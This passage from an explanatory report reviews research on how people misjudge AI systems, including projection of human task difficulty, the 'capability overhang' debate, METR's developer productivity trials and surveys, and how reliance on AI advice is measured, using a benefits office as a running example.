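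This reversal suggests that people would judge GPT-4's mistakes slightly less well, but not that they would act on more of them. At the 99% setting, the score is roughly the average doubt people would feel about the questions a model gets wrong, so people would be slightly over 60% sure of a wrong answer from either model. The researchers also divide each score by the highest the model could have reached, so making fewer mistakes does not raise GPT-4's score. The result also depends on BERT's predictions, because nobody asked the participants about GPT-4 by name.

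All eight models are now outdated. Later experiments have tested related ideas about how people react to AI errors, and one of them, described next, also found that people had inaccurate beliefs about how well a language model does mathematics. But those experiments did not repeat the comparison between small and large models, so it is unclear whether the reversal would appear with current models.

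### Judging AI by what people find hard

People may expect too much of Model B because they assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI systems. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this assumption "human projection".

The assumption works well for judging people. Suppose a manager thinks a new caseworker is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong caseworkers get 2% of easy claims and 50% of hard claims wrong, while weak ones get 20% and 80% wrong. If the new caseworker makes a mistake on an easy claim, the manager should become 91% sure that he is weak. A mistake on a hard claim should make her only 62% sure. If he gets a hard claim right, she should be 71% sure that he is strong, compared with 55% if he gets an easy one right.

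Now suppose that an AI system gets one claim in five wrong, regardless of how hard people find it. A mistake on an easy claim is no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one. A manager who judges the system like a person will lower her opinion too far after the easy mistake and raise it too far after a success on a hard claim. Dreyfuss and Raux express the degree of projection as a number λ between 0 and 1:

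perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Researchers tested whether people expect ChatGPT to struggle with the same questions that people do, using 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. Adults got 67% right on average, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT failed on about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty. The researchers asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's success and 222 to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a question, participants lowered their prediction by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They therefore expected questions that were harder for people to be harder for ChatGPT too, but the effect was about half as strong. Participants also lowered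 their estimates more after seeing a failure on an easy question than on a hard one, and raised them more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one.

A further experiment tested whether people would learn better from experience. In each of 60 rounds, 117 participants gave a question to either a person or an AI system, then saw whether the answer was right. The AI was right on 66% of questions of either colour, while people were right on 78% of those labelled blue and 23% of those labelled green. Participants then chose who would answer ten new questions of each colour. The best choice was to give the blue questions to people and the green ones to the AI, for an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20. Giving every question to the AI would yield 13.2, and giving every question to people 10.1.

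Half the participants saw a named AI that appeared to type out its answers. Of these, 34% gave it all the work and 55% split the work correctly. The others saw the same AI described as a neutral "black box", and 15% of them gave it all the work while 73% split it correctly. According to the theory, someone who expects questions that are hard for people to be hard for AI too should never settle on splitting the work, because they would expect an AI that beats people at hard questions to beat them at easy ones. More than half split the work even with the humanlike AI, so experience apparently corrects many people but not all. The difference between the groups suggests that an office should be wary of giving software a name and a personality, although each group had fewer than 60 people.

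Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. They found pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same question in different words. Parents had rated both answers in each pair equally useless, but one was a more understandable mistake. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. An answer about where to put the seat in the car is useless but related, while one about baby food is baffling.

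About 450 current or expecting parents saw the understandable mistakes, and about 450 others saw the baffling ones. The baffling mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's performance 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw baffling mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable mistakes. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the baffling group and 15 (3.3%) in the understandable group went on to use Dewey, so that difference is based on very few people.

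Both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey. Most of its answers are highly useful, so people who rejected it because of a baffling answer probably underestimated it. But everyone in the experiment saw only failures, so the experiment can't show how much ordinary users underestimate Dewey.

The mathematics results come from an old model, but the 2026 results on Humanity's First Exam showed that people and AI still find different things hard.

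### When an easy mistake makes little difference

If projection strongly affects behaviour, people should pay less for a tool that fails on easy tasks than for one that fails equally often on hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 US adults and found no clear difference.

Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where success would earn them 50 cents. The auction rules made it best for them to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

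The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could well be due to chance. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they may have missed a smaller effect.

There were still some signs of projection. People's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

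The results may differ because participants in the mathematics experiment saw a single success or failure before revising their estimate, while those in the diagram experiment saw ten attempts and then a summary with the percentage of errors. The second group knew the error rate, so they had less reason to infer the tool's ability from the type of mistake. Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters how clearly people can see where a tool fails, as well as whether the failures match their expectations. People use a pocket calculator without hesitation, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know exactly what it can do. If this is right, telling caseworkers that the summarising tool fails on handwritten letters could help more than making its mistakes look human.

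The bids also suggest that people underestimated the best tool. If a tool had kept the success rate from its demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents with one error in the demonstration and 25 cents with five. The average bid was only 6 cents lower after five errors than after one, and the bid for the best tool was furthest below its value. Part of this shortfall may have been sensible caution, because participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and could lose money.

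### Expecting one general ability

People also tend to assume that an AI system is about equally good at everything. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) investigated this with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the expected score depends on a − d, where a is ability and d is difficulty. The researchers fitted the same kind of equation to people's guesses about scores to estimate how able people thought an AI system was on each topic.

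In one study, 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had picked AI systems that were about as accurate as the other people on each topic.

Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, but expected other people to get only 0.8 more. Those who received feedback corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and very little after that. After 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

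Participants also expected the AI's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real pattern was similar for both. For example, participants paired with a weak AI lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low. People who think this way will overestimate an AI system on its worst topics and underestimate it on its best ones. In the benefits office, they might distrust the tool's summaries of bank statements because it fails on doctors' letters.

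This partly conflicts with the idea that people judge AI as they would a person. The trivia players expected the AI to be better and more uniform than people, and their guesses about it depended less on how well they thought they had done. Both tendencies can coexist, and both would lead someone to give Model B the single-variable calculus. The trivia study used AI systems from before 2023 and a task where many people expect computers to excel, so the size of the initial overestimate may differ elsewhere.

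### What people hear before they use a system

Vendors, colleagues and managers shape people's opinions of an AI system before they first use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned 162 participants to one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. A web page introduced the model, but for two thirds of the participants it described a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5, or the reverse. Participants then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

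Before starting three tasks, people who had read an inflated description of their model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. After the tasks, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised them, but a gap remained. The quality of the finished work depended on the model they actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

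Changes in people's ratings had little to do with the quality of their work. Ratings rose when people felt the model met their expectations, or when they became more confident working with it. This makes satisfaction surveys a poor way to learn which tool performs better, particularly if a manager has spent months praising one of them. The office could instead ask caseworkers to compare summaries without telling them which tool produced each one.

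The experiment may have missed a real link with quality because the grades were noisy. Another AI model, GPT-5, graded the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.3), though the human raters agreed with one another no better. The experiment also lasted a single session, and a caseworker who uses a tool every day for a year may well stop being influenced by the sales pitch. Finally, ratings of usefulness and intelligence don't give a manager the estimate of the error rate needed to decide how much to check.

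The description did change how people worked when they were inventing phrases. People who expected a strong model sent more but shorter messages, collaborated less, and submitted phrases about twice as close to the model's own wording as people who expected a weak one. The phrase task came last and was also the most open-ended, so it is unclear whether the effect depends on the kind of task or builds up over time.

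People can also misjudge "AI" because they have tried only one version of it. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many users would guess. He was responding to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had contrasted the free voice mode's blunders with the abilities of OpenAI's best paid coding product. A manager who tried only the voice mode would underestimate what the firm's programmers could do with the paid product. The manager would overestimate the firm's AI if a vendor demonstrated its best model and the firm bought a cheaper one.

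### Underestimation and the "capability overhang"

Underestimation is harder to notice than overestimation. If the benefits office trusts its tool too much, some claimants will eventually complain. But if nobody tries the tool on decision letters that it could draft well, caseworkers keep spending their afternoons writing them and nothing visibly goes wrong.

AI companies say that underuse is widespread, and some call it the "capability overhang". OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines this as the gap between what the tools can do and how a typical person uses them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published the same month, defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. These gaps are different, because a firm could use every feature of a product and get little value from it, or get a great deal from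 one simple use.

Most of the people claiming that AI is underused work for companies that sell it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote after the Davos meeting in January that companies were using powerful tools in shallow ways (Fortune, 2026). George Osborne, who runs the OpenAI programme that offers partnerships to governments, warned them in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that they could fall behind economically. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* attributes similar arguments to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's head of product, Fidji Simo. Their commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence, though they could still be right, and they can see usage data that outsiders can't.

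OpenAI's main evidence is how much computation its models use on reasoning for different users. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median user. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. Even among active users of ChatGPT's business version, 19% had never used its data analysis feature and 14% had never used its reasoning models.

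Some people use the product far more than others, but these figures do not show that the others would benefit from using it as much. Someone who wants help wording emails has little use for long chains of reasoning. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it compares users with one another rather than with the limit of what the tools can do.

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT doesn't suit most people's needs very well. He notes that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and doubts that a better model would help people who can't think of anything to ask it.

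Neither side's figures measure beliefs, so they can't show how much of the underuse comes from underestimation. Caseworkers might not use the tool for letters because they think it writes badly, or they might know it writes well but have orders to keep claimants' names out of it, or already have templates that work. The office could find out by asking caseworkers to predict how many of 50 draft letters would be good enough to send, and then having someone grade the drafts without knowing the predictions. If 45 are good enough and caseworkers predicted 15, they are underestimating the tool. But a training course about what AI can do won't help if they predicted 45 and still don't use it.

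People who use AI too little for some tasks may use it too much for others. In Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said that workers give AI tasks that are either too small, such as simple searches, or too big, such as solving billion-dollar problems. Urging such workers to use AI more could correct their underuse but worsen their overuse.

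### Whether the gap grows as AI improves

OpenAI also claims that the overhang is widening. That is plausible, since models can change within months and work habits usually take longer, but OpenAI's figures compare users at one time and so can't show a trend. Results from the 2024 survey were mixed. People's beliefs fitted the largest model best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but fitted it slightly worse than the other models when wrong answers mattered far more. Dreyfuss and Raux predict that the error will change direction as AI improves. In an extension of their theory, people who judge a task's difficulty for AI by its difficulty for humans adopt AI too late, and then use it even for tasks that people do better.

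Better AI can also make a given misjudgement more expensive. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show this with a mathematical model of a worker who has a fixed number of hours, C. Each project takes a setup time, t₀. The AI then attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the scale of the AI system and α is how well scale translates into success on this kind of task. The worker can't tell whether the output is right without checking it. If it is wrong, checking for a time t corrects it with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is therefore

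(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows s and chooses the t that seems best, but may be wrong about α. A worker who overestimates α will check too little, and one who underestimates it will check too much.

Suppose the worker has 100 hours and each project takes one hour to set up. An hour of checking then corrects 63% of wrong outputs. The table gives the expected number of successful projects for a worker who judges α correctly, one who thinks it is three times its real value, and one who thinks it is a third of its real value.

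| AI's success rate without checking | Correct belief | Overestimate | Underestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 22.6 | 35.2 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.3 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 43.1 |
| 75% | 75.0 | 75.0 | 58.8 |

When the AI's real success rate is 20%, the overestimating worker believes it is 49% and checks each project for about 3 minutes, when the best time would be 49 minutes. This worker completes fewer projects successfully than someone with no AI at all, and would have been better off with a weaker AI that succeeds 10% of the time. Qi and Wang call this the "scaling paradox", and prove that it occurs over some range of scale whenever the overestimate is large enough. In their model, underestimation reduces the benefit of a better AI but never reverses it.

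They conclude that overestimation is the more dangerous error, but in the example this holds only while the AI is weak. Once the AI succeeds half the time, the best strategy is not to check at all, so the overestimating worker makes the right choice despite misjudging the AI. The underestimating worker keeps checking and, when the AI's success rate is 75%, loses 16 of 75 successful projects. This worker stops checking, and so avoids the loss, only when the success rate reaches 87.5%.

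The firm's interests can differ from the worker's. If the firm pays for the AI each time someone uses it, a worker who rushes through many projects raises the firm's bill, and more of those projects fail. Qi and Wang show that profit then falls even more sharply than output. Mild underestimation can help the firm, because workers who check for longer start fewer projects, which lowers AI costs.

The model assumes the misjudgement, so it can't show whether better AI makes people's beliefs less accurate. But Qi and Wang give reasons why experience might not correct these beliefs. An AI system's performance varies between tasks, and vendors replace models before people have learned what the old ones could do. People who override the AI often never find out whether it was right. The trivia players' estimates fit this view, because they stopped improving well before they were accurate. However,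 many participants in the mathematics experiment learned to split the work correctly within 60 rounds, so misjudgement doesn't have to last when feedback is quick and clear.

In this model, a failed project wastes only the time spent on it. That might be roughly true of advertising slogans, but a benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim may leave somebody unable to pay the rent. If failures cause harm, checking is worthwhile even when the AI is right much more than half the time, and overestimating a fairly good system remains dangerous at higher levels of accuracy than the table shows.

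## How far people misjudge the time and effort AI saves

In Qi and Wang's model, a worker may misjudge how often the AI succeeds but always knows how long the work takes. Real workers often don't know how long their work takes. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office starts drafting decision letters with AI. Each letter now takes her 12 minutes instead of 11, because she has to write instructions and correct drafts, but she feels that the AI has halved the work because she hardly types anything. The new letters are also twice as long, and more claimants phone the office to ask what they mean. If her manager asks whether AI saves her time, she will say yes, and he will learn how fast the work feels to her, but not how long it takes or what it is worth.

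### Slower work that felt faster

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared how much time 16 experienced developers thought AI saved them with how long their work took. The developers worked on open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and improve). They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Willison reports in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

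At that rate, a task that takes an hour by hand takes 71 minutes with AI. A developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% must believe the task would have taken 89 minutes by hand.

Several things could have slowed the developers down. They already knew their code very well, worked on large, old programs, and rejected more than half of what the AI wrote. Willison suspects they were still learning to use the tools. More than half had never used Cursor, the AI code editor at the centre of the trial, and the one developer with over 50 hours of practice on it did work faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that developers in some earlier studies had no more experience with their tools and still sped up. But neither explains why the developers, who had each done about 15 of these tasks, didn't notice that AI was slowing them down.

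AI tools have changed so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date. But as of May, METR (2026) knew of no other study that had both asked people how much AI changed their speed and measured the change in a field experiment on the same people.

### Why a second trial may have understated the gains

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the estimates in February and warned that they were unreliable.

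| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so the apparent savings could be due to chance. METR was more worried about the people and tasks missing from the trial. Random assignment makes the tasks with AI comparable to the tasks without it, but it can't correct for tasks that nobody submits.

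Suppose METR invites ten developers. AI saves six of them 10% of their time and the other four 50%, for an average of 26%. The four won't do half of their work without AI for $50 an hour, so they decline, and the average among the remaining six is 10%. Suppose also that each of these six has ten tasks of equal length, and that AI saves half the time on two of them and nothing on the other eight. If the developers hold back those two because they would hate to do them without AI, the trial will find that AI saves no time.

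Both things happened, though to a lesser extent. More developers than before refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not wanting to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI.

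Some developers also failed to finish tasks that METR had told them to do without AI, and one finished none of these. If people abandon the longest tasks, working without AI will look faster than it is. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps by itself) was running, and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

METR concludes that AI probably saved these developers more time than its estimates suggest. This is plausible, particularly since the tools had improved. But the argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. Someone who refuses to work without AI may save a lot of time with it or may just find the work more pleasant. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers regardless of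 their views on AI. METR calls the results "very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate measurement of speed can overstate the value of AI, because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. In a May note, METR (2026) imagines a software engineer who, without AI, writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) in an 8-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

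The old day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, depending on how useful the extra pull requests are. If the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The three figures differ more as AI gets faster. If a pull request used to take 5 hours and now takes 1, the gains are 67% on the old work, 200% on the new work and 124% in value. Someone who looks at what they made this week and asks how long it would have taken by hand will get the highest figure. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One example is an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher far longer to build by hand but hardly matters to the project.

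This ordering depends on people knowing where AI helps them and choosing their tasks accordingly. If they are wrong, they may shift time to work that AI does badly, and the value of what they produce could even fall.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median estimates for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. These findings could both be true, because the trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value.

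The survey has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen AI users may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Surveys inside companies have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a February risk report and considered it weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

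Computer records avoid some of these problems but add others. METR (2026) used records of coding sessions to estimate that seven of its technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimate covers only the tasks they chose to do with Claude Code, so METR treats it as a rough upper limit on their overall gain.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, measured the output of Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have completed without the tools, based on the records of engineers who never used either one. Over the next four months, the users completed 24% more than this estimate, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers ran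 the same analysis with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected.

This is better evidence than a survey, and it suggests that coding agents do raise output. The 24% also comes on top of any gain from the older AI tools these engineers already had. But the engineers chose to use the agents, and some may have done so because they had a lot of suitable work coming up. A count of pull requests is also higher for people who split their work into small pieces, and it doesn't capture any decline in quality. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they note that this may have influenced the study.

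Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. He estimates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

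*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, also found that positive effects were more common in programmers' perceptions than in objective measurements. The studies used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, typically about five per study, so their results are hard to compare.

### Misjudging time and effort on small tasks

Programming takes long enough that people could lose track of time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. In one experiment, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need, with and without AI. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, either without AI or with a chatbot running GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

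| | Predicted | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time by hand | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Effort by hand (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (7-point scale) | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, which could be due to chance. They were about right on how long the tasks took by hand but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. When estimating effort, they correctly predicted how easy the tasks would be with AI but overestimated how hard they would be without it.

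On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt took over half of the time with AI, which is long for a sum that people could do in their heads. Participants expected a highly intelligent human helper to save them only about 11 seconds, so their optimism about AI wasn't just optimism about getting help.

AI did reduce the effort people reported, but by less than they had predicted. A task that feels easier may also seem shorter, which could be one reason people overestimate how much time AI saves. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

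Using AI did not make people more realistic about how much time it saves. In a further experiment with 592 participants, some had to do two tasks with AI and others two by hand. Everyone then chose how to do two more easy tasks. The first group used AI on 44.5% of these and the second on 27.7%. The first group was also less inclined to agree that working by hand was faster. Habit may partly explain this, but it also matters that the researchers hid the timer, so nobody saw how long they had taken. In the mathematics experiment with blue and green questions, where people saw every result, many learned to use the AI well.

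These tasks are much smaller than most office work, and participants who used AI had to write or paste in a prompt and then read the reply. A caseworker whose software drafts a letter at the click of a button would lose less time. The results apply best to the many small questions that people now take to a chatbot. When participants could choose, they used AI on 47% of the tasks, although people in a separate group had said they would prefer it for only 33%. People may use AI more often than they realise, so a manager who asks staff how often they use it may get too low a figure.

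### Judging one's own work

AI can also make it harder for people to tell how well they did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which about 700 people solved logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. In the first, people with AI scored about 3 points higher than expected without it, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

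People often overestimate themselves without AI too, so AI may not have caused the whole error. Usually the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, but with AI this pattern weakened or disappeared. The head of claims may therefore learn little about the quality of a decision from the caseworker's confidence. Koch also cites an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed high after they no longer had the AI.

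Better results with AI may not last once people stop using it, either. In a field experiment with 994 students, also in Koch's summary, a tutoring system that used GPT-4 raised performance during practice by 48%. When they later worked without AI, these students did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Another version, with safeguards to make students think for themselves, largely avoided this harm. An employer who timed only the work done with AI would miss this kind of harm.

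### Why individual gains may not show up in profits

People report that AI helps their own work far more often than they report that it adds to their organisation's profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents who use AI in their work, 80% said it had made them more productive. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

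These answers don't necessarily conflict. If AI makes certain tasks three times as fast, but those tasks take up only 3% of a firm's working hours, the firm saves 2% of its hours, and it may not earn anything from them. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a consultancy's survey of regular AI users, 42% of frontline employees said they saved at least 8 hours a week, but more than half of all frontline employees did not put the time they saved into strategic work. Among leaders, 60% said they saved that much. Everyone estimated their own time, so the survey doesn't show whether leaders exaggerated or AI helps more with their kind of work.

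In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 finance executives how much AI had raised labour productivity at their firms in 2025. The average answer was 1.8%. When the researchers calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to AI, it was only about 0.8% in high-skill services and finance, and about 0.4% in the other sectors.

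The researchers think the difference probably arises because some revenue has yet to arrive and some improvements in quality don't yet show up in revenue. The executives could also have overestimated the gain, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Even the lower figures depend on how well the executives could tell which changes in revenue were due to AI.

Executives and employees also disagree about how much AI will raise productivity. When Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to both groups in the United States, executives predicted a rise of 2.3% over three years and workers predicted 0.9%, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody can yet say which group is closer, but the executives were predicting a large change from the previous three years, when 89% of executives across the study's four countries had seen no effect on productivity.

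### What a firm can measure instead

To measure how much time its summarising tool saves, the benefits office can randomly assign claims to be decided with or without summaries, and time both groups. It should list the claims before assigning them, so that caseworkers can't hold back the ones they would hate to do by hand. It should also track claims that nobody finishes. If caseworkers refuse to work without the tool, the office could test the next tool by giving it to teams in a random order and comparing those that have it with those still waiting. For each claim, it should record both the caseworker's working time and the time until the claimant gets a decision, because a caseworker can do other things while the software runs.

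It should then add the time that other people spend as a result. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, shows how easy it is to miss this time. The researchers asked respondents how many hours their own tool had saved them or added to their work, which left out the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. Respondents who complained about wrong or low-quality output reported the same median saving as the others, 9 hours in the past week.

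Suppose a claim takes 15 minutes without the tool and 7.5 minutes with it. For 1,000 claims a week, the caseworkers' time falls from 250 hours to 125, a saving of 50%. But if the summaries also lead to 20 more wrong decisions a week, each taking 3 hours to correct, and the office spends 12.5 hours rereading 50 whole files as a check, the total rises to 197.5 hours and the saving falls to 21%.

The office should estimate the number of wrong decisions from those checks, not from appeals. It should also report errors separately from hours, because 3 hours of staff time does not reflect all the harm of wrongly refusing somebody benefits.

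Some work is too varied to time this way, so a firm may have to ask people instead. METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, for example how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. It also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may give less biased answers than the workers.

Where the office can measure the saving, the caseworkers and the head of claims should write down their estimates first. If the head of claims expects a 50% saving and the result is 21%, she has a reason to be more careful with her next estimate, including for work that nobody can time.

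## Reliance on AI advice, defined and measured

Caseworkers' reliance on an AI tool is what they do with its output. The head of claims can ask them how accurate they think the tool is and how much time it saves them, but asking is a poor way to learn how far they rely on it. Suppose the benefits office buys a second tool, which recommends paying or refusing each claim. A caseworker whose decision matches the recommendation may have followed it, or may have read the file and reached the same decision independently. To tell which, the office has to know what the caseworker would have decided without the tool.

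### Why trust questionnaires do not measure reliance

As with older automation, people's trust in an AI system and their reliance on it can differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments on reliance and note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust. People can also express high trust in a system because it agrees with them, which does not show whether they would notice its mistakes. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, lists several in which people's answers about trust did not match their behaviour.

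Even trust is hard to measure with questionnaires. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024), 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated the AI on the field's most common trust questionnaire, which dates from 2000. Its designers meant it to measure one attitude, but the answers fitted two better, trust and distrust, so a single score loses information. Many researchers write their own questions instead, which makes their results hard to compare.

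Even a better questionnaire would not measure whether people follow the right pieces of advice, which matters most. Two caseworkers could both rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and follow half of the tool's recommendations, even if one followed mostly correct recommendations and the other mostly incorrect ones. Questionnaires are more useful for explaining behaviour the office has already observed, such as why caseworkers reject good advice.

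### The advice experiment

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. The researchers know the correct answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure or a longer version of it. Four showed people the advice from the start, and some of these used both procedures.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, ran a typical one. They gave 46 people the symptoms of fictitious patients and asked whether each had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants chose a disease, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their minds. They did this 120 times, 60 with each of two AI models. The researchers picked 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each model, so that there would be enough of both to analyse. Participants therefore saw an AI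 that was wrong half the time, although the models had been wrong on only 18% and 27% of test cases. Someone who rejects a lot of advice in such an experiment might sensibly accept more of it from the same model at work.

Organisations can tell whether a person relies on an AI only when the two disagree. If both say "influenza" and the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference.

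Suppose a claims officer decides 1,000 claims in this way. The AI and the officer disagree on 200 of them, and because the only answers are yes and no, exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 140 cases and the officer in 60. There are four possible outcomes, which von Felten and colleagues take from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues:

| | Officer adopts the AI's answer | Officer keeps his own answer |
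| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, officer wrong (140 cases) | Correct AI reliance: 70 | Incorrect self-reliance: 70 |
| AI wrong, officer right (60 cases) | Overreliance: 20 | Correct self-reliance: 40 |

The officer rejects half of the right advice and accepts a third of the wrong advice. He makes 110 correct decisions, 70 by accepting right advice and 40 by rejecting wrong advice. That is more than the 60 he would have got right alone, but fewer than the 140 he would have got right by always following the AI.

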